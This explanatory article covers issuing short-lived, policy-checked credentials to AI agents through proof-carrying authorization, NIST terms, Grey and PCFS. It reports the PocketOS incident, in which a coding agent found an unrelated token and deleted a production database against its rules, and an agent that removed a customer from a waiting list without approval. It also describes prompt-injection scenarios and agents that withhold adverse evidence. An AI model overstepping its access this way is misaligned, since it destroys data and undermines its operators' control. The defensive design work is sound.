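# Issuing short-lived credentials to AI agents on proof that a policy is satisfied

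## Credentials, policies and the trouble with standing access

An AI agent is a program driven by a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Companies now let agents operate their cloud infrastructure, the rented computers, disks and databases on which their services run. To change anything there, an agent needs a credential, such as a key or token, that the system accepts as authority to act. Usually the agent holds this credential all the time, and it permits far more than any single task needs. Several research groups have designed an alternative in which the agent has no lasting authority. The agent proposes an action, and if a checker establishes that the action satisfies a written policy, a trusted component creates a short-lived credential for that action only. The versions for AI agents date from 2026 and are mostly prototypes, but the idea descends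 from proof-carrying authorization, a line of security research begun in 1999.

A company might use an agent to look for waste in its cloud account. The agent requests permission to terminate a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that a cloud provider rents out, because the machine appears idle. Terminating an idle machine would save the company a little money, but termination is permanent, and a mistake would take down a service.

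### Who is asking, and what they may do

When that request reaches the cloud provider, the provider must establish who sent it (authentication) and whether that sender may take the requested action on that machine (authorization). Administrators usually bundle permissions into a role, such as "server administrator", and attach the role to the accounts that need it. An account with the role then has standing access, which means it holds those permissions even when no task requires them.

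Programs mostly identify themselves with tokens, which are strings of characters attached to each request. The most common kind, the bearer token, works for whoever holds it, so anyone who copies one gets its owner's access. Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, adds that a bearer token can confirm that a program may reach a resource but carries little information about whether a specific action is appropriate. For example, such tokens are poorly suited to expressing a rule that an agent may place orders of up to $2,000 each but no more than $50,000 in a week. Whether the next order is acceptable depends on how much the agent has already ordered that week, and a token issued before those orders cannot contain that total.

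Hash functions and digital signatures make it possible to tie an approval to one exact request. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, and a good one makes it impractical to find two messages with the same hash. Changing a single digit in the message produces a completely different hash. A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. Software normally signs the hash of a message rather than the message itself, so nobody can move a signature from "terminate machine 17" to "terminate machine 71". The signature is good evidence of who approved which text, but it doesn't show that the approval was wise.

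Deciding on a request and enforcing the decision are separate jobs, often done by separate software. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the standard names for the components involved. A policy decision point evaluates the request against the applicable policies and decides whether to permit it. A policy enforcement point carries out the decision by allowing or refusing the request. A policy information point supplies facts needed for the decision. The policy is a set of machine-readable rules about which requests are permitted under which conditions. The context is the set of facts about the system that those rules rely on, such as ownership, traffic or the time of day. For the idle machine, a small service might make the decision, the provider's programming interface might enforce it, and a monitoring system might count network traffic. A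 correct decision does not protect the machine if another route to it has no enforcement point.

Agents can already use existing identity standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists several, including OAuth, which governs how services generate and deliver authorization tokens, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) judge OAuth adequate for a single step of delegation but find no mapping from its permissions to what an agent can do. They also observe that SPIFFE authenticates the running process but doesn't guarantee what that process will do next.

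### Why standing access suits agents poorly

A conventional program makes the calls its programmers wrote, so whoever runs a nightly backup job can read the code, list the few operations it performs and grant permission for exactly those. Nobody can draw up such a list for an agent, because the model picks its steps as it works and may pick different ones tomorrow from the same instructions. Under the long-standing security rule of least privilege, an account should hold only the permissions its work requires. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply this rule when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action. They put these questions to the public, and NIST has not yet turned the replies into a standard. NIST summarizes the comments and invites more on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent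 Identity and Authorization* (the "SI" is for super intelligence).

People who cannot predict what an agent will need tend to grant too much. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, describes a hypothetical organization that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. The organization reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can alter contracts and approve payments. In the audit logs, these actions look like the normal activity of a trusted agent. The agencies call this pattern by its traditional name, the confused deputy, which means a program with high privileges that does something for a person who could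 not have done it directly.

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same form, as text, so a sentence planted in an email or a web page can work as an order. This is called prompt injection. Operators often respond by instructing the agent to keep away from production, the live systems that customers depend on. Silverlock rejects this approach in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare: "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." The instruction influences which calls the model tends to make, but it does not stop a call once the model has made it. Silverlock also points out that an agent's run may last minutes, while the keys it uses often follow conventions for service accounts built for payroll systems and nightly batch jobs, and remain in logs and memory long after the run has ended. Alarms tuned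 to human speed do not help much either, because an agent with a database connection and outbound internet access can copy a table to an outside address before such an alarm has finished sampling.

Ordinary access control has most trouble with well-formed requests. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an update agent has wide write access so it can install software patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. No check failed, because the agent's credential was genuine and its permissions covered the deletion. Similar harm can occur without an insider. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes a reported incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not reverse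 it.

Narrower roles solve only part of the problem. A role that only allows terminating virtual machines would keep the cost-cutting agent out of the payroll database. But it would still cover every machine in the account at all times, and the most likely mistake is that the agent picks the wrong machine. The role would also stay in force after the facts that justified it had changed. A machine that was idle on Monday may be serving customers by Thursday. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of stale "allow" decisions, where a system checks permissions once at start-up and never again.

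Deciding how little access each job needs also takes work, and Silverlock notes that policy owners may over-grant to avoid support tickets. Actual practice seems cruder than a debate about fine-grained roles would suggest. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings used by several programs. The provider cannot tell from a shared key which agent sent a request.

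### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations and customers. The founder, Crane, described the sequence the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion required a token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. A single call then took nine seconds to delete the production volume and the backups that Railway stored in it.

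Crane had created the token only to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had account-wide scope, "the maximum access possible", which covers everything in every workspace the account belongs to. The staging job did not need any power over production or the ability to delete a volume.

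The two accounts disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively root, meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to one workspace, or to one project down to a single environment, but concedes that the right choice was not obvious when creating one. If Abdelwahab's facts are correct, Crane was wrong that every token is all-powerful, but may have been right that the available tokens did not restrict operations. Abdelwahab describes limits on where the narrower tokens work but none on which operations they allow. Only the OAuth route, meant for outside applications, comes with granular permissions. If the domain work concerned production, a token confined to the production environment might still have allowed the same volume to be deleted.

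Railway's programming interface behaved as its designers intended. It ran a valid command sent with a valid token, as it would have for a deployment script. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface had no such delay. Railway has since added one, which is a worthwhile fix that limits the damage from a bad deletion but doesn't change who may delete what.

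Farrant (2026) reported in the Euronews article *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that rental businesses lost access to customer records and bookings during an outage of more than 30 hours, and that Crane confirmed the data's recovery the following Monday. Some readers blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane answered, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The distinction matters little for security, because a token in a readable file is available to every program that can read the file, whether or not its owner intended that.

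Much of the press attention went to the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, so the confession is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. It is still some evidence of which rules the agent had been given. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands, and Crane says the rules it cited match both Cursor's documented prompt and PocketOS's own project settings. If so, the deletion happened despite a written prohibition in force at the time.

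### Propose, check, issue, act, expire

With the alternative, there is no such token to find. The agent proposes an exact action on a named resource. A verifier, a trusted component outside the agent's control, checks an authorization proof, which is any checkable object offered to show that this one request satisfies the policy. If the check succeeds, a second trusted component, the broker, issues a credential within an approved boundary that sets the action, the resources, the duration and the attached duties. The agent presents the credential at the enforcement point to carry out the action. When the credential expires, the agent again has no authority. It keeps an identity throughout so that the verifier knows who is asking, but that identity does not grant access by itself.

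Issuing credentials on proof that a policy is satisfied differs from rotating them, the common practice of having software replace each key every day or every hour. Rotation limits how long a stolen key works, but it doesn't check what the key will be used for, and the new key has the same permissions as the old one. Rotation might have saved PocketOS's database if the token had happened to expire before the agent found it in the file. If the token had been only ten minutes old, the database would still have been lost.

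Several designs fall between rotating credentials and issuing one for each action. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools, and access only to the projects the user selects. An agent can still apply a permitted tool to the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that these limits stop it from going rogue is too strong. Silverlock goes further, with a credential that lasts for one task and a separate component that judges every action within the task. A typical grant might let an agent read three named tables for ten minutes. Stricter schemes issue the credential only after the particular action has passed its check.

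Suppose the policy lets an agent terminate an idle machine only if the agent's own team owns the machine, the machine has no production label, and it has had no network traffic for fourteen days. The agent proposes to terminate machine 17. It may have concluded that the machine is idle from a quick look at processor use or a stale note in a ticket, but this doesn't matter as long as the verifier takes the owner, label and traffic from the company's inventory and monitoring systems and not from the agent. If all three conditions hold, the broker issues a credential that is valid for five minutes, allows the agent only to terminate machine 17, and requires it to save a copy of the disk first. If a planted email persuades the agent to terminate machine 18, it can't use this credential to do so. If the agent later finds a second idle machine, it has to submit a new proposal.

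The example doesn't specify what the agent must give the verifier as proof. It could be a logical derivation of permission from the policy, as in proof-carrying authorization, or a decision record approved by several evaluators, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the conditions hold without revealing the data behind them.

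## Logical proofs that a request is permitted

In proof-carrying authorization, the requester must prove that its request is permitted. The relevant authorities, such as an administrator or whoever maintains the staff roster, write their rules and facts as formulas in a formal logic and sign them. The requester gathers the formulas it needs and derives the permission from them, using a few fixed inference rules to justify each step. The verifier does not have to search for a derivation itself. It checks the signatures and every step, confirms that the conclusion applies to the current request, and refuses access if any check fails.

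The design joins two older ideas. One is a logic for determining who is behind a network request and whether to trust them on it, which Abadi, Burrows and colleagues set out in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993). The server still had to do the reasoning. The other is proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996. A program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient checks the proof instead of having to trust the program's author. *LARK* (2026) builds on this idea. AI agents write proofs about AI-generated programs for graphics processors, the proof checker Lean checks the proofs, and whatever an agent generates is "trusted for nothing". In *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (1999), Appel and Felten applied proof-carrying to access requests, so that the requester supplies the proof and the server only checks it. Other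 researchers later called this "proof-carrying authorization", because the proof establishes what the requester may do rather than who it is.

### Who says what

The logic records who made each signed statement with an operator called "says". Abadi and colleagues write "A says s" when the principal A has stated s, where a principal can be a person, a machine, a group or a cryptographic key. If Dana says that an agent may terminate machine 17, proving that the agent may do so also requires the premise "Dana controls s", which is short for "if Dana says s, then s". An access control list, which lists who may do what to a file, becomes a list of such premises.

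Ordinary logical inference applies within one principal's statements, so if Dana says s and also says that s implies t, then Dana says t. A statement carries over from one principal to another only if some premise allows it. If a thief takes Dana's key and signs a contradiction, Dana now "says" everything, including that anyone may delete the payroll database, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The administrator still says only what she said before, and the damage is confined to matters on which somebody's rule gives Dana control. If statements were not attributed to speakers, a single contradiction would permit every request.

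The logic can also express a joint signature, where a policy trusts two people together but neither alone, and delegation, where whatever A says counts as if B had said it (A "speaks for" B). Abadi and colleagues considered an axiom that would let every principal decide who else speaks for it. They left it out because it would let any member of a group admit new members, though it seems harmless when the principal is one person.

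### A derivation for machine 17

Suppose the company adds a human check to its rule about idle machines, so that the engineer on call for the team that owns the machine must consent. Four parties each sign one statement:

- The administrator signs the rule. For any agent *a*, machine *m* and engineer *e*: if Inventory says that *m* is unused, and Roster says that *e* is on call for *m*, and *e* says that *a* may terminate *m*, then *a* may terminate *m*.
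- Inventory, the company's record of its machines, signs that machine 17 is unused, meaning that it has no production label and has had no traffic for fourteen days.
- Roster, the on-call schedule, signs that Dana is on call for machine 17.
- Dana signs that the agent may terminate machine 17.

The administrator has authority over the account, so the agent must derive "Admin says mayTerminate(agent, 17)". The steps below follow the rules that *An Introduction to Proof-Carrying Authorization* (Garg, 2007) uses to show that a student may download articles from a digital library. An arrow means "if … then", and a chain of arrows lists conditions that must all hold.

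| Line | Formula | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For all *a*, *m*, *e*: (Inventory says unused(*m*)) → (Roster says onCall(*e*, *m*)) → (*e* says mayTerminate(*a*, *m*)) → mayTerminate(*a*, *m*) | The administrator's rule, with "Admin says" set aside for now |
| 2 | (Inventory says unused(17)) → (Roster says onCall(Dana, 17)) → (Dana says mayTerminate(agent, 17)) → mayTerminate(agent, 17) | Line 1, with the agent, machine 17 and Dana filled in |
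| 3 | (Roster says onCall(Dana, 17)) → (Dana says mayTerminate(agent, 17)) → mayTerminate(agent, 17) | Line 2 and Inventory's statement |
| 4 | (Dana says mayTerminate(agent, 17)) → mayTerminate(agent, 17) | Line 3 and Roster's statement |
| 5 | mayTerminate(agent, 17) | Line 4 and Dana's consent |
| 6 | Admin says mayTerminate(agent, 17) | Line 5, with "Admin says" restored |

Garg's rules let a derivation set "Admin says" aside only if the conclusion is also something the administrator says, so line 5 never holds independently of the administrator. Line 4 has the form "Dana controls mayTerminate(agent, 17)". The on-call record makes Dana's statement count, but only for this machine.

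Without Roster's statement, the first three lines still stand, but line 3 requires "Roster says onCall(Dana, 17)" and nothing supplies it. Dana's consent is correctly signed, but no rule connects it to the permission. If the agent signs "Dana is on call" itself, the result is "agent says onCall(Dana, 17)", which doesn't meet the requirement because the statement must come from Roster. Dana can't vouch for herself for the same reason. If Roster's statement were present but Dana had consented to terminating machine 18, the derivation would reach line 4 but go no further, because her statement would not match the condition.

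The verifier receives signatures made with keys, so it needs to know whose keys they are. Appel and Felten give an example in which a client, Alice, wants to read a file called foo on Bob's server. Bob starts with three premises: he trusts Charlie to certify keys, he knows Charlie's key, and Alice controls "read foo". Alice sends two signatures, Charlie's on the statement that a certain key is hers, and her own on "read foo". Charlie's signature establishes that Charlie said the key is Alice's, and since Bob trusts Charlie to certify keys, he can conclude that it is hers. Her own signature then establishes that Alice says "read foo", and her control over that statement completes the proof. In the same way, a full derivation for machine 17 would begin by tying each of the four signatures to its signer. Signers can also put time limits in their statements. For example, Roster could sign "if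 it is before Friday at 9:00, Dana is on call", and the verifier would add its own clock reading as a premise.

The agent chooses which statements to submit, so it can leave out any that count against it. Abadi and colleagues encountered this problem in rules that admit one group except for members of another. A requester gains nothing by proving that he belongs to the excluded group, and a server on a network can often establish that someone is a member but not that he isn't. Inventory must therefore sign a statement that machine 17 has no production label. If the rule instead refused any machine for which a "production" record was submitted, the agent could get its request approved by withholding the record.

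### Hard to find, easy to check

Garg illustrates the difficulty of finding a derivation with a file that can be read by the system's root user, the file's owner, and anyone the owner has allowed. When Alice asks for the file, the server may have to try all three explanations, while Alice usually knows which one applies to her. The combinations multiply when rules depend on other rules and delegations pass through people and groups that the server has no record of. Abadi and colleagues found that a fairly general version of the decision takes exponential time and feared that their algorithms "would not run fast enough in practice", so they restricted the language until a quick algorithm existed.

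Appel and Felten kept the expressive language. Their logic lets each organization define its own notions of delegation or group membership and prove rules about them. But the logic is undecidable, so no program can take an arbitrary statement and always determine whether it has a proof. A server that searched for proofs might run forever, with no way to tell whether it would eventually find one.

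Checking a proof avoids this trouble because the proof already records every choice. In Garg's notation, the outermost symbol of a proof determines which rule produced the last line, and so which lines must come before it. The verifier can therefore work backward without guessing, in time proportional to the length of the proof. The checking program can be small. Appel and Felten specified their inference rules in 46 lines, plus about a dozen for arithmetic, and the core of the general-purpose checker they used had 1,540 lines. Alice's proof that she could read the file was 123 words long.

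An agent can therefore search for the proof even if nobody trusts it. If it hallucinates a step, the proof fails the check. If it gives up too early, an action that the company's policy permits is blocked, which is inconvenient but doesn't breach security. Software verification already works this way. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a coding agent submits a proof to the checker Coq, which returns the failed step and the unproved goal. The agent revises the proof until Coq accepts it or the agent runs out of retries.

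An agent's tireless search can be a drawback, though, because the verifier accepts any valid derivation, including one that combines two people's rules in a way neither foresaw. Abadi and colleagues avoided such surprises by having the server consider each entry in an access control list separately, even though this can refuse requests that the entries together would permit. A proof-carrying system lacks that protection, and an agent that can try thousands of combinations is well placed to find ones that nobody intended.

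The checker must also be strict about what it accepts as a proof. *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web* (Bauer, Schneider and Felten, 2002) describes an attack in which the client submits an axiom that asserts what it has to prove. The paper's server rejected any proof that contained the client's own axioms, and it verified signatures and times itself before adding them as premises. It also checked that the proof was of the right statement, since a client could otherwise send a valid proof of something else. Checkers for AI-written mathematics need the same precautions. In *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests whether language models can prove mathematical conjectures, a program called SafeVerify confirms that the model proved the assigned statement and used only three permitted axioms. An older Lean checker confirmed only that the submitted material was sound.

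### Web pages and office doors

Bauer, Schneider and Felten built their system by extending a standard web server and browser. In their example, a professor posts exam answers that only students in CS101 may read, and only after 8 p.m. Alice requests the page at 9 p.m., and the server replies with the statement she must prove. Software on her computer signs the request and tries to build a proof, but it doesn't yet have the professor's rule. It fetches the rule from the server and assumes that the server's clock is within five minutes of its own, but it still can't complete the proof because it has no evidence that Alice is in the course. Keys in this system include web addresses where their owners publish further statements. The software follows the address in the registrar's key, downloads a signed record of Alice's enrollment, and completes the proof.

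Without the time condition, fetching the protected page took 3.2 seconds when neither side had anything stored from earlier visits, and about one second in a typical case. An unprotected page took 0.05 seconds. Finding a proof took at least 0.2 seconds, and longer as the user collected more facts. The system had to reveal its rules to clients because they needed them to build proofs. To limit this, the server made clients prove their right to a directory before showing them the rules for the files inside.

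The Grey system used this method in an office building, where smartphones built the proofs and sent them to the doors. *Device-enabled authorization in the grey system* (Bauer, Garriss and colleagues, 2005) describes a project to equip more than 65 doors on two floors. *Efficient Proving for Practical Distributed Access-Control Systems* (Bauer, Garriss and Reiter, 2007) reports that Grey had been running for over a year. It guarded about 35 resources, including doors and computer logins, and more than 35 people used it daily.

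Often the statement needed to complete a proof did not exist yet. If Charlie wanted to enter a machine room that Alice managed, her phone had to find a new statement that would let him in if she signed it. A straightforward search on a Nokia N70 took more than five minutes. The researchers cut this to two seconds for the most common options. Their program worked out chains of delegation in advance and postponed any step that required asking a person or another device until it was clear that the answer would help. An agent that lacked only Dana's consent could use the same technique to ask Dana for a signature without involving the administrator.

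Bauer, Cranor and colleagues found in *Comparing Access-Control Technologies* that people carried out their intended policies more accurately and securely with Grey than with keys. *Lessons learned from the deployment of a smartphone-based access-control system* (2007), another study of the trial, also recorded failures, misunderstandings and unintended uses. The trial showed that ordinary people could tolerate proof-carrying authorization, but it involved only a few dozen colleagues opening doors, so it is weak evidence about agents that send requests all day and may be under an attacker's influence.

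*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to attach to every tool call a proof, written in Lean, that the call is permitted. A program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's worked example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip under a contract that caps spending at €2,000, requires hotels to be rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows only the consulate to receive the passport. A planted message tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent tries, but it would have to prove a false statement, so the Airlock blocks the call without needing to detect the injection.

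In these proofs, the agent shows that an action keeps to the contract whatever happens next, according to a model of what each tool does. It doesn't have to assemble permissions signed by different authorities, as it does in the derivation for machine 17. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that a policy engine, which decides each request by itself, can enforce only rules simple enough to decide on the spot, whereas a proof checker can enforce any condition that the parties can state precisely. This is an advantage for a contract with many possible outcomes, but it matters much less for machine 17, where a policy engine could look up the three facts and apply the rule almost at once.

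### What an outsider can recheck

Even for a simple rule, a derivation is useful after the request has been granted. Suppose machine 17 turns out to have been important, and an outside auditor asks why the agent had permission to terminate it. If the policy engine just returned "allow" and the enforcement point acted on it, the auditor has nothing to examine. A log entry would show that the engine allowed the request, if nobody has altered it. But the auditor can't check whether that decision was correct unless the log also contains the rule and the facts at the time.

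A signed "allow" is harder to forge, and it lets the auditor confirm which service approved which request. But it doesn't include the reasons for the approval, and a service with a bug or under an intruder's control would have produced an equally valid signature.

The auditor can use the derivation and its four signed statements to repeat the whole check on her own computer, with a checker she chose herself. She needs the signers' public keys, and she has to accept that the administrator had authority over the account. She doesn't have to trust the agent, and she has to trust the verifier only for the clock reading, if one of the statements had a time limit. She can check that Inventory signed a statement that machine 17 was unused, but she can't check whether that was true. Her conclusion covers only this request. Proving something about every request that a policy could permit is a separate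 task, which analysis tools for Amazon's policy language Cedar perform.

Some systems can't check a derivation. Appel and Felten imagine a disk controller, Doris, that is too specialized to run a proof checker but trusts Bob to check proofs for her. Alice sends her proof to Bob, who checks it and signs a certificate that Doris accepts. Doris gets only a signed "allow" and can't check the reasoning behind it, but Bob can keep the derivation for anyone who wants to recheck it. Cloud providers are mostly in Doris's position, since their interfaces accept tokens rather than derivations. Appel and Felten warn that Bob shouldn't sign a conclusion that depends on the current time, because it may have become false by the time Doris reads the certificate.

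## Exchanging a proof for a credential

Bob's certificate for the disk controller Doris can go stale because it records a conclusion but not the circumstances in which the conclusion holds. PCFS, the system Garg and Pfenning describe in *A Proof-Carrying File System* (2010), avoids this problem. A trusted verifier checks a proof once and gives the user a signed capability, an unforgeable token that names an operation its holder may perform. The verifier writes anything in the proof that might change before the token is used into the token as a condition, and the file system tests those conditions at access. Garg and Pfenning call the token a procap, short for "proven capability". Earlier file systems had used capabilities, but none had issued them in exchange for proofs.

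The main reason for the exchange was speed. A local file system performs several thousand operations a second, which leaves a few microseconds (millionths of a second) for each permission check. *A Proof-Carrying File System* (Garg and Pfenning, 2009), an earlier and longer report, describes a case study on the rules for classified information in the United States. Some of its proofs had 1,100 steps and relied on 70 signed certificates, and the verifier took nearly 100 milliseconds to check one. Checking such a proof at every access would limit the file system to about ten operations a second. A first version of PCFS checked proofs at every access, and the delays were visible.

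Cloud interfaces accept tokens, not proofs, so an agent needs the exchange even if it terminates only one machine an hour and could easily spare 100 milliseconds to have a proof checked each time. In PCFS, the component that guards the files doesn't depend on the logic. It would work just as well with any other kind of proof whose verifier issued tokens in the same format.

### From policy to file access

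As in other proof-carrying systems, a user who wants to read a file gathers certificates, signed by administrators, that state the policy's rules and facts, and uses them to prove "admin says may(user, file, read)". Here "admin" is the principal with final authority over access. PCFS includes a search program that usually finds a proof in several hundred milliseconds.

The user gives the proof and certificates to the verifier, which checks every signature and every step of the proof. If they are all correct, it issues a procap for that user, file and permission, so it acts as both verifier and broker. It signs the procap with a message authentication code, a kind of signature made and checked with the same secret key, which only the verifier and the file system have. Checking a code takes one or two microseconds, but anyone who can check one can also forge one. An outside auditor therefore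 can't rely on a procap and still needs the proof and certificates.

The user then puts the procap in a store inside the file system, at a path made up of the user's ID, the file's path and the permission. When a program tries to open the file, PCFS looks up the procap, checks its signature and conditions, and either opens the file or returns an error. Programs make the same system calls as before and never handle procaps, so word processors and spreadsheets run without changes. Garg (2009), in *Proof Theory for Authorization Logic*, adds that the file system checks that the user making the call is the one named in the procap. This check prevents a thief who copies Bob's procap from using it from another account.

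Only a special account can read the signing key, and the verifier runs under that account no matter which user starts it. PCFS denies this account access to all ordinary files, so an intruder who took over the account could forge procaps but would need to break into a second account to use them.

PCFS doesn't require a proof for new files. When a program creates a temporary file, no administrator has written a rule for it yet, so PCFS automatically gives the creator procaps to read, write and delete the file for a fixed period. A company whose agent creates temporary machines would probably need a similar exception, and would have to decide how long the access should last.

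### Conditions written into the credential

The verifier has to check a proof about a future time. Whether Bob may read a file next Tuesday depends on who owns it then. The verifier can't determine today who that will be or when Bob will open the file.

Garg and Pfenning illustrate their solution with a simplified version of the rules for classified files. An employee may read a file if his clearance is above the file's classification and the owner permits it. Alice owns /secret.txt, a file labeled "secret". The human resources department certifies that Bob is an employee with top secret clearance from 2007 to 2009. Alice signs a statement that Bob may read the file from 2008 to 2009.

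Bob's employment, his clearance and Alice's permission come from signed certificates, which the verifier can check immediately. The file's owner and label come from the file system's records, which may change. When the verifier reaches a step that depends on those records, it copies the claim into the procap without checking it, and the file system checks it against its records when Bob opens the file.

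The verifier handles time in a similar way, using the symbol *ctime* for the unknown moment of access. To use Alice's permission at *ctime*, the proof needs *ctime* to fall between the start of 2008 and the end of 2009. The verifier can't settle this yet, so it writes both limits into the procap. It settles any comparison that doesn't depend on *ctime* right away. The finished procap has four parts:

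| Part | Content of Bob's procap |
|---|---|
| Right granted | Bob may read /secret.txt |
| Conditions on system state | Alice owns /secret.txt, and its label is "secret" |
| Conditions on time | 1 January 2008, 00:00:00 ≤ *ctime* ≤ 31 December 2009, 23:59:59 |
| Signature | A message authentication code over the other three parts |

The other certificates also cover these two years, so Alice's dates are the ones that matter.

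Because the verifier doesn't check the current state, Bob can get a procap before the file meets the conditions. If Carol owns the file today and will transfer it to Alice on Friday, Bob can tell the search program to assume that Alice is the owner. His procap won't open the file until Friday.

The logic in Garg and Pfenning's *Stateful Authorization Logic* can't determine who owns a file, and leaves such questions to external procedures. This makes new conditions fairly easy to add. For a second case study, on course materials at their university, they needed a condition that a file is inside a particular directory, and they report that adding it took less than ten minutes of programming.

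State conditions are of little use if the user or agent they restrict can change the state. Under the usual Unix-style permissions, anyone who can write to a file can also change its attributes, so a user with write access could relabel a top secret file as "secret". PCFS requires a separate permission, called "govern", to change a file's owner or security labels. Similarly, an agent shouldn't be able to remove the production label from a machine it wants to terminate.

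### Why two partial checks are as good as one

Splitting the check could in principle let something through that a single check at the moment of access would have caught. Theorem V.1 in Garg and Pfenning rules this out. Let *M* be the proof, Γ the signed certificates and *s* the statement to be proved, such as "admin says may(Bob, /secret.txt, read)". Let *u* be the time of access and *E* the state of the file system at that time. In slightly simplified notation:

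- *M* :: *E*; Γ ⊢ *s* @ *u* means that *M* is a valid proof of *s* from Γ, at time *u* and in state *E*.
- verify(*M*, Γ, *s*) = (*c*, *i*) means that the verifier accepts *M* in advance and produces the time conditions *c* and the state conditions *i*.
- *c*[*u*/*ctime*] is *c* with the actual time of access in place of *ctime*.

The theorem has two halves:

- **Soundness:** if verify(*M*, Γ, *s*) = (*c*, *i*), and *c*[*u*/*ctime*] is true, and *i* is true in *E*, then *M* :: *E*; Γ ⊢ *s* @ *u*.
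- **Completeness:** if *M* :: *E*; Γ ⊢ *s* @ *u*, then verify(*M*, Γ, *s*) = (*c*, *i*) for some *c* and *i* such that *c*[*u*/*ctime*] is true and *i* is true in *E*.

Soundness means that a procap opens a file only when the full proof would be valid at that moment. Completeness means that the procap works whenever the full proof would be valid. Since both properties hold for every time *u*, the verifier only has to check a proof once. Garg notes that the user can then use the procap repeatedly for as long as the proof authorizes access.

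Garg and Pfenning prove soundness by going through the logic's rules one at a time, since a proof is valid if every step is valid. For the step "Alice owns /secret.txt", the rule requires the claim to be true in state *E*. The verifier skipped that test, but the file system performs it at access. For a step that uses a dated certificate, the verifier makes some of the date comparisons the rule requires, and the file system makes the rest.

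If the verifier left out one of the conditions, this argument would fail at the step that needed it. Suppose Bob's procap had no condition on ownership, and Alice gave the file to Carol in March 2009. The full proof would now fail at "Alice owns /secret.txt", because the administrator's rule accepts permission only from the owner, but the procap would still open the file. If the procap had no end date, Bob could still read the file from 1 January 2010, even though the step that uses Alice's permission would fail because the permission had expired.

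The theorem covers only one particular proof, and the policy may allow access on other grounds. Suppose an official lowers the file's classification from "secret" to "confidential". Bob's clearance is more than sufficient, but his procap stops working because its proof relied on the old label. He has to submit a new proof, which is inconvenient but doesn't give him any access the policy forbids.

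### What the checks cost

Garg and Pfenning compared PCFS with a file system they built the same way but without access checks. Looking up a file's metadata took 27.7 microseconds without checks and 42.2 microseconds when PCFS already had the procap in memory, so testing a cached procap's conditions took about 14.5 microseconds. When PCFS had to fetch the procap from the store, the lookup took 173.2 microseconds, of which the check took 145.5, mostly to read and parse the procap. More complicated conditions in other procaps took up to 100 microseconds to test. Garg and Pfenning estimate that checking a procap is about a hundred times faster than checking a proof and its certificates.

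Even a few cache misses slowed lookups more than expected from these figures. With 98% of the procaps in memory, the average lookup took 84.2 microseconds, twice as long as with all of them in memory. If each miss had taken only as long as the uncached figure implies, the missing 2% would have added less than 3 microseconds to the average.

For a more realistic test, Garg and Pfenning unpacked, compiled and deleted the source code of OpenSSL, a cryptography library. This took 126 seconds on PCFS and 114 seconds without the checks, so the checks made it about 10% slower. Doing the same five times with Fuse, a smaller program, took 79 seconds instead of 77, or about 2.5% longer. The OpenSSL test creates and deletes more files, and PCFS has to create six automatic procaps for each new file. Linux's ordinary file system took only 94 seconds for OpenSSL and 70 for Fuse, mostly because it doesn't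 route calls through a separate program, as both test systems do.

These figures don't include the time to build and verify a proof, which can total half a second or more. An agent that needs a new credential for every action would face that delay each time, though it is short compared with the seconds a language model may spend choosing the action.

By default, PCFS checks a procap when a program opens a file but not when the program later reads from it. If an official reclassifies the file while Bob has it open, he can keep reading until he closes it. An option adds a check to every read and write. Garg and Pfenning found that these extra checks did not significantly affect speed as long as the procaps were in memory, so there seems little reason to leave the option off for sensitive files.

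### When the rules themselves change

Theorem V.1 allows the state and the time to change between the two checks, but it assumes that the certificates in Γ stay the same. Chaudhuri had already studied what happens when the policy changes after a capability is issued, in *On Secure Distributed Implementations of Dynamic Access Control* (2008). Garg and Pfenning say that this paper inspired the design of PCFS.

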